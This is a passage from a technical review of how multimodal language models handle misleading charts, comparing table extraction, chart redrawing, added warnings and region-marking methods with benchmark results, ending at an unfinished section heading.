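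The DePlot experiments suggest that the choice of model to answer questions from the table could matter a great deal. GPT-3 scored 36.5% on ChartQA's human-written questions and FlanPaLM scored 57.8%, with both models using tables from the same extractor and writing out their reasoning. Both are long obsolete and the charts were ordinary, so the 21-point difference doesn't carry over directly, but it is larger than most of the gains and losses in the newer study.

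A hand-checked sample points the same way. Tonglet and colleagues took 30 misleading charts and checked the tables from four extractors (the three open models and DePlot) along with Qwen2.5-7B's answers. The published percentages work out to these counts:

| Extracted table | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Correct (47) | 29 | 18 |
| Incorrect (73) | 20 | 53 |

Qwen2.5-7B answered 62% of the questions correctly when the table was correct, so better extraction alone would still leave many errors. The researchers found that most failures with a correct table involved misleaders that remain in the table, such as cherry-picking. A stronger answering model might handle some of these by sorting the rows or recognizing that data are missing. The 62% is only a rough guide, since the charts with correct tables may also have had easier questions.

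The second row shows that 20 of the 49 right answers came from incorrect tables. In these cases, the right answer was typically "not enough information", and the model chose it because the table had gaps or wrong values. The model answered correctly from 27% of the incorrect tables, about what guessing would produce. The method's scores therefore overstate how often it recovers the data and reasons correctly from them.

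### A later test on a stronger model

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on Qwen3-VL-8B, a newer open model similar in size to the three above, using the 305 test questions from Misleading ChartQA and 110 charts they had collected.

| Test and method | Correct | Trap answers | Other errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading ChartQA, from the image | 45.57% | 40.00% | 14.43% |
| Misleading ChartQA, from the table | 49.18% | 29.51% | 21.31% |
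| Collected charts, from the image | 35.45% | 31.82% | 32.73% |
| Collected charts, from the table | 36.39% | 20.91% | 42.73% |

On Misleading ChartQA, answering from the table alone reduced the number of trap answers by 32, but other errors rose by 21, so the model gained only 11 correct answers. On the collected charts, trap answers fell by 12 and other errors rose by 11, a gain of one correct answer.

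The fall in trap answers is expected if the table removes the misleading shapes. On Misleading ChartQA, the fall is slightly larger after subtracting the ordinary mistakes that probably matched the trap by chance. After this subtraction, about 33 points of trap answers remain when the model sees the image, and 19 when it works from the table. Those 19 points may come from misleaders that survive in a table, or from tables that already contain the distortion.

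The rise in other errors shows that a model can avoid the trap and still answer wrongly when the table has wrong or missing values. Replacing one wrong answer with another does little to help a user who needs the correct figure. It matters more where the concern is disinformation, because the trap answer is the false conclusion that the chart promotes, while the other errors don't all support the same message. Testers should therefore report trap answers and other errors separately, as Zhang and colleagues did, because accuracy alone would suggest that the table had hardly any effect.

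Even the modest gain may not be real. In a separate experiment by Zhang and colleagues, what appears to be the same unaided model scored 52.13%, with 27.21% trap answers. Compared with that run, the table lowered accuracy by 3 points and did not reduce trap answers. The collected charts have only one run from the images, so they can't be used to check this.

In the same experiment, the model also answered without the image from a plain-text version of each chart's text and numbers, which software had extracted. It scored 46.89%, with 30.16% trap answers. That is close to the result for table-based question answering and about 5 points below the score from the images. Zhang and colleagues explain that a bare list of numbers doesn't show which are data labels and which are axis ticks. A table avoids that problem only if the extractor has matched each number to the right item.

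The small gain for Qwen3-VL-8B is consistent with the large gains for the three older models. Those models started at about 24% and reached 40% to 44%, while Qwen3-VL-8B started at 46% on Misleading ChartQA and reached 49%. The tests differ, so the scores aren't strictly comparable, but the method brought accuracy to roughly 40% to 50% on these two tests and to only 36% on the collected charts. Scores at that level are an improvement for a model that would otherwise be near chance, but not for one that already reads misleading charts about that well. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which scored 70.49% on the same 305 questions from the images, would need a much better table and answerer to gain anything.

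Zhang and colleagues don't specify in the main text which model answered from the table, so a weak model may have lowered this result too. Because they tested the method only on misleading charts, the only measured drop on ordinary charts for models released since 2025 is GPT-5-mini's 20.1 points. Part of that drop comes from using a 7-billion-parameter model to answer from the table.

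## Where table extraction fails

A correct table removes the distortion caused by an inverted axis, but a model has to read that axis correctly to produce the table. If it misreads the axis, the table's numbers will be wrong, and the text-only model that answers the question can't check them against the chart.

### From a mark to a number

To extract a table, a model has to find the marks (bars, points or slices), match each one to its name and its axis, and convert its position into a value. It can skip the conversion if the chart prints the value next to the mark. Otherwise, for an axis with a linear scale, the conversion is:

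value = a + (b − a) × (h − h₁) ÷ (h₂ − h₁)

Here a and b are the values of two neighbouring ticks, h₁ and h₂ are their heights in the image, and h is the height of the mark. A multimodal language model usually writes out the numbers without showing this calculation, but the formula identifies what it has to get right.

A truncated axis does not interfere with any of this. Suppose that on the truncated home-sales chart the ticks for 15,000 and 16,000 are 200 pixels apart, and the top of the 2015 bar is 102 pixels above the lower tick. The formula gives 15,000 + 1,000 × 102 ÷ 200 = 15,510, one more than the true figure. Truncation makes the reading more precise, because each pixel represents 5 homes on this chart but 55 on a chart of the same height that runs from zero to 16,500.

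The same formula works for an inverted axis, but the model will misread values if it ignores the order of the ticks and treats a higher position as a larger value. With uneven ticks, the formula works only between neighbouring ticks. If the ticks are 10, 20, 40 and 45, a point halfway between the second and third is 30, but a model that expects steps of 10 will read it as 25. An axis with too wide a range squeezes the marks together, so a small error in position becomes a large error in value.

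A dual axis makes the matching step difficult. A point's height corresponds to a value on each scale, and its position doesn't show which scale applies. For every series, the model has to work that out from the legend, the colours or the axis titles. 3D effects make the position itself ambiguous, because a bar that stands in front of the axis has no single height to compare with the ticks.

### Accuracy by misleader

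Tonglet, Tuytelaars and colleagues manually checked the tables that InternVL2.5-8B extracted for the ten most frequent misleaders in their test. The counts below are calculated from their published percentages.

| Misleader | Correct tables | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation | 6 of 7 | 85.7% |
| Truncated axis | 17 of 21 | 81.0% |
| Cherry-picking | 4 of 6 | 66.7% |
| Uneven ticks | 6 of 12 | 50.0% |
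| Unsuitable axis range | 7 of 15 | 46.7% |
| Inappropriate aggregation | 3 of 8 | 37.5% |
| Odd item order | 3 of 9 | 33.3% |
| Inverted axis | 4 of 26 | 15.4% |
| 3D effects | 1 of 12 | 8.3% |
| Dual axis | 0 of 8 | 0.0% |

Misrepresentation ranks first because these charts usually print the relevant value on the bar or slice, so the model can copy it. A correct table would remove the three lowest-ranked misleaders, so table-based question answering should help most with those charts, but this model rarely produced a correct table for them.

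Some extraction failures have nothing to do with the misleader. Cherry-picking, inappropriate aggregation and odd item order mostly leave the axes and shapes sound, yet the model wrote a correct table for only 10 of the 23 charts with these misleaders (43%). Tonglet and colleagues mention that maps and scatter plots are hard to extract because they contain so many elements. The model wrote a correct table for only 5 of the 46 charts with inverted axes, 3D effects or dual axes (11%), so these misleaders probably do make extraction much worse. The comparison is rough because the groups contain different types of chart, and the paper gives no matching figure for ordinary charts. The model extracted none of the eight dual-axis charts correctly, but a sample that small is also compatible with a true success rate as high as one in three.

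### The same data drawn twice

Tonglet and colleagues give three examples from CHARTOM in which InternVL2.5-8B extracted an accurate table from the ordinary chart and a wrong one from the misleading version.

The first pair shows shipments of CDs, with an inverted axis on the misleading version. The round numbers are presumably the true ones.

| Year | Ordinary chart | Inverted axis |
|---|---|---|
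| 2017 | 50 | 33 |
| 2018 | 35 | 49 |
| 2019 | 30 | 53 |
| 2020 | 15 | 90 |

Shipments fell, but the table extracted from the inverted chart shows them rising. Reading an inverted axis the wrong way up replaces each value with a constant minus that value. The first three rows fit this closely, since their two columns add up to 83, 84 and 83, but the last row adds up to 105, so it must contain another error as well. Removing the image doesn't help if the trap answer is already in the table. A text-only model given the right-hand column would report a rise, the same false conclusion a hurried reader draws from the chart.

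The second pair is a bar chart of six companies, with and without a 3D effect. If we again take the round numbers as the true values, the model's errors were 2, 0 and 5 for the three companies on the left and 8, 7 and 16 for the three on the right. This agrees with the paper's explanation that the 3D effect distorts the apparent size of the right-hand bars. The model read company F's value as 66 instead of 50, which put it above company A, the company with the highest true value. Most of the test's questions on 3D effects ask for a ranking, and errors of this kind would make the answer wrong.

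In the third pair, the series Bacteria stays at 2,500 for five years, while the series Tomainia falls from 4,000 to 3,300 but remains ahead throughout. The table extracted from the dual-axis version puts Bacteria ahead in 2020 and 2021 and both series at 2,450 in 2022. According to Tonglet and colleagues, the model read both lines against the left axis, then switched to the right axis for the last year. That can't be the whole explanation, because a constant series would have the same value every year on any single axis, but the model gave Bacteria values of 3,400, 3,600, 3,700 and 3,700 for the first four years. It must also have misjudged the line's position or confused it with the other line.

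Across all 56 CHARTOM pairs, the two extracted tables matched exactly in only 4 cases (7%) and partly in another 13 or 14. The results were about the same for Qwen2VL-7B, Ovis1.6-9B and InternVL2.5-8B. Exact agreement is a very strict standard. Models often misread unlabelled values slightly, so two ordinary charts of the same data might not produce identical tables either. The study didn't make that comparison, so it can't show how many of the mismatches the misleaders caused.

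### Right and wrong tables, right and wrong answers

The sample of 30 misleading charts that Tonglet and colleagues checked by hand also shows how the four extractors differed. Qwen2.5-7B answered from every table, and the published percentages work out to these counts:

| Extractor | Right table, right answer | Right table, wrong answer | Wrong table, right answer | Wrong table, wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
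| Qwen2VL-7B | 7 | 3 | 5 | 15 |
| Ovis1.6-9B | 8 | 6 | 6 | 10 |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 10 | 6 | 3 | 11 |
| DePlot | 4 | 3 | 6 | 17 |

For all four extractors, the most common result was a wrong table and a wrong answer. By the paper's own numbers, InternVL2.5-8B produced a right table with a wrong answer twice as often as a wrong table with a right answer. This contradicts the paper's text, which names Ovis1.6-9B as the only extractor for which a right table with a wrong answer wasn't the rarest result.

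When a model answered correctly from a wrong table, it had typically picked "cannot be inferred" by luck. Suppose a chart shows two years of sales and the question is about the whole decade. "Cannot be inferred" is correct, but a model whose table has lost a row may pick it only because of the missing row. The same defect could make the model pick that answer when the chart does contain the information. Testers should therefore score questions whose correct answer is "cannot be inferred" separately, since bad extraction can raise accuracy on them.

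Correct tables mostly led to wrong answers when they still contained the misleader. If a chart lists its items in an odd order, the table keeps that order because the extraction prompt doesn't ask for sorted rows. For example, a chart might list cases as 90 on 3 May, 75 on 1 May, 60 on 4 May and 45 on 2 May. Every number in the extracted table would be correct, but the column would fall steadily from top to bottom, even though the values in date order are 75, 45, 90 and 60. A program could sort these rows before the model receives them, but a table of cherry-picked data contains no sign that anything is missing.

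### Specialised extractors

On misleading charts, answers based on the tables that DePlot and MatCha extracted were about as accurate as answers based on the three general models' tables. Tonglet and colleagues conclude that small specialised models are a strong alternative.

The hand-checked sample of 30 charts casts doubt on that conclusion. DePlot and InternVL2.5-8B had the same score on the full test, but in the sample DePlot extracted 7 correct tables and InternVL2.5-8B extracted 16. Six of DePlot's ten right answers came from wrong tables. The sample is small, but the difference is large enough to suggest that answer accuracy is a poor measure of how well a model extracts data.

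The specialists did worse than InternVL2.5-8B on ordinary charts. Tonglet and colleagues attribute this to the variety of charts in VLAT, which includes bubble charts and treemaps that neither specialist had learned to read. A newer test supports the idea that such models generalize poorly to unfamiliar charts. In *Self-Ensembling Vision-Language Models for Chart Data Extraction*, Berkane, Wang and Majumder (2026) made 1,000 charts from World Bank data in varied styles. The charts had no printed values and about seven times as many data points as a typical ChartQA chart. They scored the extracted tables from 0 to 100, giving credit for cells with the right row and column names and values close to the true ones, and deducting points for missing or invented cells.

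| Model | ChartQA charts | World Bank charts |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.23 | 87.83 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 87.71 | 60.99 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 91.43 | 52.91 |
| GPT-5.1 | 84.80 | 51.26 |
| DePlot | 88.32 | 23.06 |

DePlot performs as well on ChartQA as Gemini 2.5 Pro, a far larger model, but many ChartQA charts are simple and have their values printed on them. On the World Bank charts, DePlot scores about a quarter as much. A good ChartQA score therefore doesn't show that an extractor will be reliable on dense or unlabelled charts.

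### How accurate current models are

The same figures show that extraction remains difficult for much newer models. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.6, from late 2025 and early 2026, both lost a great deal of accuracy on the World Bank charts. Scores also varied widely by chart type. Gemini 2.5 Pro dropped from 95.18 on grouped bars to 79.20 on area charts, and GPT-5.1 dropped from 67.91 to 29.48. The filled regions in an area chart overlap or are stacked, so the height of an edge may not be the value of the series.

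He and colleagues tested the layout of extracted tables separately from their numbers. In a pilot test, Gemini 2.5 Flash got the rows and columns right for 194 of 200 ChartQA charts. They then gave the model 50 charts with printed values and the same 50 without them. When it filled in the whole table at once, its average error was 1.3% with the labels and 7.2% without. Asking for one value at a time didn't help.

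Their main test has 3,600 unlabelled charts, and the prompt supplies an empty table for the model to fill in. They divide each error by the largest value in the chart, so that a tiny slip near zero doesn't count as an enormous percentage. The average errors for three of the best general models were:

| Model | All | Bar | Line | Scatter | Pie | Radar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5V | 5.94% | 3.83% | 5.56% | 4.79% | 9.24% | 13.03% |
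| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.72% | 3.78% | 4.35% | 2.63% | 11.58% | 28.01% |
| GPT-4.1 | 7.49% | 10.53% | 6.43% | 5.77% | 4.59% | 8.83% |

GPT-4.1 did best on pie charts and worst on bar charts, so no chart type is easy for every model. Extraction errors matter most when the values are close together. On a chart of the home sales with an axis starting at zero, an error of 10.53% would be about 1,700 homes, more than twice the 794-home difference between the two years. The extracted table could therefore put the years in the wrong order even though the chart isn't misleading.

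Neither of these studies included misleading charts. Mahbub and colleagues had models from 2024 and 2025 extract data from misleading charts as the first step of their correction method, but they report only its effect on the final answers, not how often the extracted data were right. In one of their examples, Gemini 2.5 Flash noted that an axis was truncated but still wrote the wrong value for the Russian Federation, while Gemini 2.5 Pro got it right.

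The hand check of InternVL2.5-8B appears to be the only published measurement of extraction accuracy broken down by misleader, and it covers a small model from 2024. Today's leading models may read inverted and dual axes far better. This would be fairly easy to test, because Mahbub and colleagues drew their 800 pairs from known data tables, and a script could compare a model's extracted values with those tables.

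### Checking an extracted table

Before relying on a table, a practitioner can ask the model for the axis ticks alone, from bottom to top. A program can then test them with rules from Tonglet, Zimny and colleagues, which flag an inverted axis if the sorted values run against the default direction, and a dual axis if two vertical axes have different tick labels. The older models copied axes more reliably than whole tables, so this check can work when table extraction fails. If it finds either fault, a person should look at the chart before anyone uses the numbers.

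When the chart prints its values, the extracted numbers should match them. A mismatch means that the model misread the chart or that the bars contradict their labels. Charts without printed values allow cruder checks. The extracted values should lie within the range of their axis, and the slices of a pie chart should add up to 100%. One practitioner interviewed by He and colleagues complained that models often repeat a value in several consecutive cells. Repetition is only a warning sign, though, because a series can be constant, as in the dual-axis example.

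Extracting the table several times catches another kind of error. Berkane and colleagues extracted each chart's table up to 20 times, lined up the results and took the median of each cell. Qwen3-VL's score on the World Bank charts rose from 52.91 to 56.23, while the cost for 1,000 charts rose from $0.63 to $9.03. Charts on which the runs disagreed more tended to have less accurate tables, but the correlation was modest (about −0.3 to −0.4, where −1 would be perfect).

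Repeating the extraction is less promising for misleading charts. Berkane and colleagues warn that a model can make the same mistake every time, so the runs agree and the error goes unnoticed. For example, a model that always assumes higher points mean larger values will misread an inverted axis in every run. Agreement between two extractions is therefore only weak evidence that the chart hasn't misled the model, though it is good evidence against a random error.

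A stronger check is to plot the extracted values over the original image, using the chart's own axes, and see whether they land on the marks. The practitioners He and colleagues interviewed similarly trusted manual extraction tools because they could see which point each number came from. The wrong CD figures would fail this check because, on the inverted axis, the value of 90 for 2020 would appear far below the chart's point for that year.

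## Redrawing the chart from the extracted data

Redrawing means using software to plot the extracted values with ordinary settings, then asking the question about the new chart. The model that answers still works from an image, but the original designer didn't choose the new chart's axes and shapes.

### The procedure

Tonglet and colleagues redrew charts in three steps:

1. The multimodal language model extracts the table, with the same prompt as for table-based question answering.
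2. Qwen2.5-7B, the text-only model, receives the table and the type of chart (bar or line, for example). It writes code for Matplotlib, a widely used plotting library for the programming language Python.
3. A program runs the code. If the code works, the new chart replaces the original, and the multimodal model answers the question about it. If the code fails, the model answers from the original chart.

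Qwen2.5-7B never receives the original image, so it can't copy the axis settings. It does need the chart type, which isn't labeled on a bare image. The researchers assumed the type was known and suggest that a user or a classifier could supply it.

In the example of the GDP chart with uneven ticks, the redrawn chart spaces them evenly. The line is then correctly steeper from 2000 to 2003 than from 2005 to 2008, and the model's answer changes from wrong to right.

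### What the default settings change

Tonglet and colleagues name inverted axes and uneven ticks as misleaders that Matplotlib's defaults avoid. The fate of the others follows from how the library draws charts, assuming that the table is correct:

| Misleader | What Matplotlib draws by default |
|---|---|
| Inverted axis, uneven ticks | An upward axis with even steps |
| Truncated axis on a bar chart | Bars that start at zero |
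| Truncated axis on a line chart | An axis fitted to the data, often truncated again |
| 3D effects | Flat shapes |
| Misrepresentation | Bars that match the table |
| Dual axis | Both series on one axis, where the smaller may look flat |
| Odd item order | The order in the table |
| Cherry-picking, missing normalisation | The same incomplete data |

Redrawing the data as a line chart can bring back a truncated axis that a table would have removed. When Matplotlib plots the two home-sales figures, 15,509 and 16,303, as bars, the axis runs from zero to about 17,100. When it plots them as a line, the axis runs from about 15,470 to 16,340, because Matplotlib adds only 5% of the data's range at each end. The line climbs through 91% of the chart's height, and its axis starts even higher than that of the misleading bar chart, which starts at 15,000.

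The prompt doesn't include an instruction to keep the defaults, so the text-only model could still write code that truncates or inverts an axis. But some distortions are unlikely to return by accident. Mahbub and colleagues had to edit some of their misleading charts by hand, including those with a gap in the middle of an axis, because neither Matplotlib nor the charting language Vega-Lite supports these distortions directly.

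The defaults also change the colours. If a question is about "the red line", the original red series may now be blue, and Matplotlib draws the fourth series in red. The model could then answer about the wrong series even though every value is right.

### Accuracy on redrawn charts

Tonglet and colleagues tested redrawing on the same three models from 2024 and the same questions as table-based question answering.

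| Model | Misleading, original | Misleading, redrawn | Ordinary, original | Ordinary, redrawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ovis1.6-9B | 24.5% | 39.2% | 56.5% | 53.2% |
| Qwen2VL-7B | 22.4% | 32.2% | 48.4% | 46.0% |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 23.8% | 25.9% | 57.3% | 52.4% |

On misleading charts, Ovis1.6-9B answered 21 more questions correctly and Qwen2VL-7B 14 more, both significant gains. InternVL2.5-8B answered only three more correctly. On ordinary charts, the three models' accuracy fell by 3.3 points (four questions), 2.4 points (three questions) and 4.9 points (six questions), respectively, but none of these drops was significant. The researchers therefore call redrawing the more attractive option when accuracy on ordinary charts is the priority.

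But 124 ordinary charts are too few to rule out a loss of this size. If redrawing turned 12 of InternVL2.5-8B's right answers into wrong ones and 6 wrong answers into right ones, the net loss would be the observed six, but McNemar's test would return a p-value of about 0.24. The 95% confidence interval would run from a loss of 11.5 points to a gain of 2. If answers changed at that rate, a test would need about 480 questions for an 80% chance of detecting the loss. The scores of all three models also moved in the same direction. For InternVL2.5-8B, redrawing scored the same on ordinary charts as table-based question answering, so it avoided none of the loss there and gave up most of the gain on misleading charts.

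One possible reason for the smaller gains is that redrawing makes the model read a chart twice. A table gives the answering model the numbers directly, but if the new chart doesn't print them, the model has to estimate them again from the heights of the bars.

Keeping the same model for the final answer affected two other models in opposite ways. With redrawing, GPT-5-mini, released in 2025, gained 2.8 points on misleading charts and lost 3.2 on ordinary ones, a change of four questions in each case. When Qwen2.5-7B answered from GPT-5-mini's tables instead, the loss on ordinary charts was 20.1 points. Most of that larger loss probably came from the weaker answering model rather than from extraction errors, although the fallback to the original image also protects the redrawing score. ChartGemma gained only 2.1 points on misleading charts and 1.6 on ordinary ones from redrawing, compared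 with more than 20 on each from table-based question answering.

Adding a chain of thought greatly improved InternVL2.5-8B's accuracy on misleading charts but slightly reduced Ovis1.6-9B's, and it reduced accuracy on ordinary charts. InternVL2.5-8B had also gained more than 10 points from chain of thought without redrawing, so the redrawn chart may account for little of its improvement.

Zhang and colleagues later tried redrawing with the newer Qwen3-VL-8B.

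| Test and chart shown | Correct | Trap answers | Other errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading ChartQA, original | 45.57% | 40.00% | 14.43% |
| Misleading ChartQA, redrawn | 44.26% | 35.41% | 20.33% |
| Collected charts, original | 35.45% | 31.82% | 32.73% |
| Collected charts, redrawn | 38.18% | 20.91% | 40.91% |

On the 305 questions from Misleading ChartQA, redrawing removed 14 trap answers but added 18 other errors, so the model lost four correct answers. On the 110 collected charts, it removed 12 trap answers and added nine other errors, so the model gained three correct answers. Neither change in accuracy is large enough to matter. The unaided model scored 52.13% in a separate run by Zhang and colleagues, and the first result would look worse against that score. They did not test redrawing on ordinary charts.

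### How redrawing fails

Tonglet and colleagues checked what happened to 30 misleading charts for each of the three older models. The reported numbers are counts, although the caption again labels them as percentages. One InternVL2.5-8B case is missing.

| Outcome | Qwen2VL-7B | Ovis1.6-9B | InternVL2.5-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map, so no redrawing | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Code did not run | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Wrong chart design | 4 | 3 | 2 |
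| Right chart, wrong values | 7 | 12 | 8 |
| Right chart, right values | 11 | 11 | 13 |

The researchers didn't redraw maps because Matplotlib alone can't draw them well. For maps, and whenever the code failed, the model answered from the original misleading chart. This happened for eight of Qwen2VL-7B's 30 charts. Across the whole experiment, the code succeeded least often for scatter plots (79%) and stacked bar charts (80%), which have many elements and need longer programs. A stronger model than Qwen2.5-7B would probably make fewer coding mistakes, but it couldn't correct the values in the table.

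Wrong values were the most common fault, and they came from the extraction step. They are dangerous because they can go unnoticed in the new chart. For example, a correct program given the table that reversed the fall in CD shipments draws a rising line on a normal axis. The tick values in the original chart could expose the mistake, but someone who sees only the new chart has no reason to doubt it, because its design has no faults.

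The models that redrew charts more accurately didn't always gain more in answer accuracy. InternVL2.5-8B produced the most charts with the right design and values but gained least, while Ovis1.6-9B produced the most charts with wrong values and gained most. The sample is small, and wrong values don't always lead to wrong answers. Even so, a tester should check the new charts directly rather than infer their quality from the answers.

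Other researchers have found that a single attempt at rebuilding a chart is rarely enough. *Chartographer* (2026), which rebuilds charts to make new test questions, has a multimodal model compare each rebuilt chart with the original, list the differences and improve the data and code. With a misleading chart, this loop would push the model to copy the misleader. It would be safer to rebuild the chart with all its faults, revise it until its values match the original's, and only then plot those values with default settings. Neither Tonglet and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues included such a check in their tests.

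### Tools for human readers

Chart designers have had automatic checkers for years. These tools, called visualisation linters, flag problems in the code behind a chart, much as ordinary linters flag suspicious code in a program. *VizLinter* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2021) checks Vega-Lite charts against 41 rules, then selects repairs that fix as many violations as possible while changing the chart as little as possible.

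VizLinter needs the chart's Vega-Lite specification and data, which a screenshot doesn't include. Its rules also mainly concern broken charts, such as those that apply a logarithmic scale to negative temperatures. One of its 24 repair actions makes an axis start at zero, but none corrects an inverted axis, and the researchers deliberately left out dual axes. In their study, 20 people with visualisation experience corrected 77% of the errors in 15 faulty charts before they consulted the tool. This suggests that people making charts could use some help, but it doesn't measure how well the tool protects readers from deception.

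Many linters give only text warnings, which don't show where on the chart the problem is (*Why Change My Design*, 2023). In *Annotating Line Charts for Addressing Deception*, Fan, Ma and colleagues (2022) start from an image and put the explanation on the chart itself. A related patent application, *Systems and Methods for Annotating Line Charts in the Wild* (2023), describes extracting features from the image, comparing them with accepted guidelines and adding visual and written notes. This approach requires no source code, but it works only for line charts, and Lo and Qu (2024) warn in *How Good (Or Bad) Are LLMs at Detecting Misleading Visualizations?* that even slight extraction errors can undermine the system.

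*De-rendering, Reasoning, and Repairing Charts with Vision-Language Models* (Bonás, Sinnona and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer system that converts a chart image into Matplotlib code, has a language model list design flaws, and lets the user choose which to fix. Code can preserve axis settings that a table would lose, so a later step can find and correct a faulty one. But the conversion works poorly on charts from scanned documents and publications. The evaluation grouped 10,452 recommendations for 1,000 charts by topic and didn't test whether the repaired charts had the right values.

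MisVisFix (2025), by Das and Mueller, is the closest of these tools to redrawing. Claude 3.7 extracts the data from an uploaded image, and both Claude 3.7 and GPT-4.5 look for the 74 faults listed by Lo and colleagues. Each model then writes plotting code for a corrected chart. If the code fails, the system sends the error message back to the model so it can try again, whereas Tonglet and colleagues' procedure goes back to the original image. The reported code success rates were 94.3% for GPT-4.5 and 88.7% for Claude 3.7.

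The models in MisVisFix also work from identified faults, so they can do more than apply default settings. In one example, the system replaced a dual-axis chart with separate line charts, which avoids squeezing both series onto one scale. In another, it turned a crowded pie chart into a sorted bar chart. Such changes would suit a reader who wants a clearer chart, but a question about "the largest slice" would no longer fit the bar chart.

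Das and Mueller tested the system on 360 misleading and 90 valid charts, and it reached an F1 score of 0.96 for finding faults. The same models scored 0.69 without the structured prompts. VizLinter scored 0.61, but only on the charts for which the researchers could obtain or rebuild a Vega-Lite specification, about 35% of the total. Five visualisation experts rated the suggested improvements 8 out of 10 on average. These results don't measure how often the corrected charts had accurate values, or whether people or models answered questions better with them.

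Unlike the automatic procedure, MisVisFix has a panel where the user can upload the original dataset if extraction fails. Uploading the data avoids wrong values, the most common cause of bad redrawn charts. An analyst checking a colleague's report can often get the data, but someone who finds a chart on social media usually has only the image.

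## Keeping the image and adding text or checks

Table-based question answering and redrawing both withhold the original chart from the model that answers. Other methods keep the chart and add something, such as a warning, a written copy of the data or a separate inspection of the axes. If the added text contains a mistake, the model can in principle still check it against the chart. The drawback is that the misleading shapes stay in the prompt.

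### Four additions that failed

Tonglet and colleagues tried four additions on the same three open models from 2024 that they used for tables and redrawing. One was a warning that the chart had a design flaw, followed by a definition of its misleader. For the other three, the model wrote out the chart's axes, its data table or both, and then received that text with the image and the question. Each cell below gives accuracy on misleading charts first, then on ordinary ones.

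| Added to the image | Qwen2VL-7B | Ovis1.6-9B | InternVL2.5-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 22.4% / 48.4% | 24.5% / 56.5% | 23.8% / 57.3% |
| Warning | 23.1% / 50.8% | 29.4% / 55.7% | 24.5% / 57.3% |
| Axes | 21.7% / 48.4% | 28.0% / 51.6% | 23.8% / 56.5% |
| Table | 28.0% / 50.0% | 21.0% / 46.8% | 25.9% / 50.8% |
| Table and axes | 28.0% / 47.6% | 23.8% / 49.2% | 25.2% / 54.8% |

No addition produced a significant gain. The warning helped Ovis1.6-9B most, by 4.9 points, or seven of the 143 questions. The warning's gains came mostly on the real charts, where the answer may already be in a model's training data.

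Even these small gains are a best case, because the researchers took the name of the misleader from the test's own labels. A working system would have to detect the misleader first and would sometimes name the wrong one. The researchers also used the same warning for every chart with the same misleader. For a truncated axis, they told the model that the axis didn't start at zero or had a gap in the middle, but not which axis it was, where it started or what to do about it.

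The paper doesn't give the wording of the warning used for ordinary charts, which have no misleader to name. Accuracy on these charts changed by at most three questions, but without the wording we can't tell how much harm a false warning would do.

Bad tables lowered two models' accuracy on ordinary charts even though the models still had the original chart to check against, which is the main reason for keeping the image. With the table added, Ovis1.6-9B answered 12 fewer questions correctly and InternVL2.5-8B eight fewer. When a text-only model answered from the same two models' tables without the image, the losses were 11 and six.

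### Do models prefer the image?

Tonglet and colleagues conclude that the models are biased towards the image and underuse the table. Accuracy on misleading charts was 40% to 44% with the extracted tables alone, and 21% to 28% with the same tables plus the image.

The comparison changes the answering model as well as the input, though. Qwen2.5-7B answered when the image was left out, while the multimodal models answered when it was included, and they may be worse at working from tables. Isolating the image's effect would require the same multimodal model to answer from its table with and without the chart. Two of the models didn't ignore the table entirely, since adding it made some of their answers on ordinary charts worse.

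The hand check of 30 misleading charts, in which the models often copied the axes correctly and still answered wrongly, gives better evidence that they made poor use of the added text. Adding up the three models' results gives these counts:

| Extracted axes | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Correct (68) | 18 | 50 |
| Incorrect (22) | 9 | 13 |

The models answered 26% of the questions correctly when the axes were right and 41% when the axes were wrong. The second group is too small for that difference to mean much, but there is no sign that correct axes helped. By contrast, when Qwen2.5-7B was given tables without the image, it answered 62% of the questions correctly from correct tables and 27% from incorrect ones.

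This is partly because the axes alone rarely contain the answer. The model still has to find the top of a bar or the end of a line in the image and work out its value from the ticks. For a pie chart, the "axes" are only the names of the slices, which don't help with a 3D effect.

The prompt also told the models to give only the final answer, so a model that received a list of descending ticks could not write out that the axis was inverted and that a falling line therefore meant a rise. Tonglet and colleagues tested written reasoning with table-based question answering and redrawing, but not with any of these four additions.

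### Having the model mark the misleading part

Instead of supplying a warning, a system can ask the model to find the problem itself. Chen and colleagues proposed such a method in 2025 with the Misleading ChartQA test, under the name Region-Aware Misleader Reasoning:

1. The model receives the chart without the question. It works through a checklist of the title, chart type, axes, legend, visual encoding, choice of data, scales and annotations. It then writes the coordinates of any misleading regions and explains each one.
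2. A script draws boxes around those regions on a copy of the chart.
3. The model receives the original chart, the marked copy, the explanations and the question. The prompt cautions that the marks may be wrong.

Accuracy rose for 13 of the 16 models. The changes for six of them, in percentage points, were:

| Model | Accuracy | Trap answers | Other errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | +8.3 | −1.6 | −6.8 |
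| Gemini 2.0 Flash | +5.6 | −4.7 | −0.9 |
| GPT-4o | +4.2 | −5.2 | +1.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | +4.1 | +6.4 | −10.5 |
| InternVL2.5-78B | +0.8 | +0.9 | −1.1 |
| DeepSeek-VL2-Tiny | −8.5 | +5.3 | +3.2 |

o1 gained the most, mainly because it made fewer ordinary errors. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave more trap answers after looking for misleading regions than before. For these two models, the extra step seems to have worked more as a second careful look at the chart than as a defence against deception. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, however, did avoid more traps.

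Some of the smaller gains may not be real, because the scores don't all seem to cover the same questions. The sample had 605 questions, but no whole number of correct answers out of 605 gives either of Qwen2.5-VL-72B's scores, 41.04% unaided and 43.38% with the method. Those scores fit 174 correct out of 424 and 190 out of 438, so some of the difference could come from scoring different questions.

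The prompt for the unaided models already described the chart as "potentially misleading", so the gains are relative to models that had received a general warning. Even with that warning, no unaided model reached 50%. Both prompts also required the model to commit to a letter on the first line and explain the choice afterwards.

Chen and colleagues didn't test the method on ordinary charts, where its first step might cause errors. A model told to look for misleading regions may report some that aren't there, as Gemini 2.5 Pro did with most of the faultless pairs in the test by Lalai and colleagues.

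### Writing a structured description first

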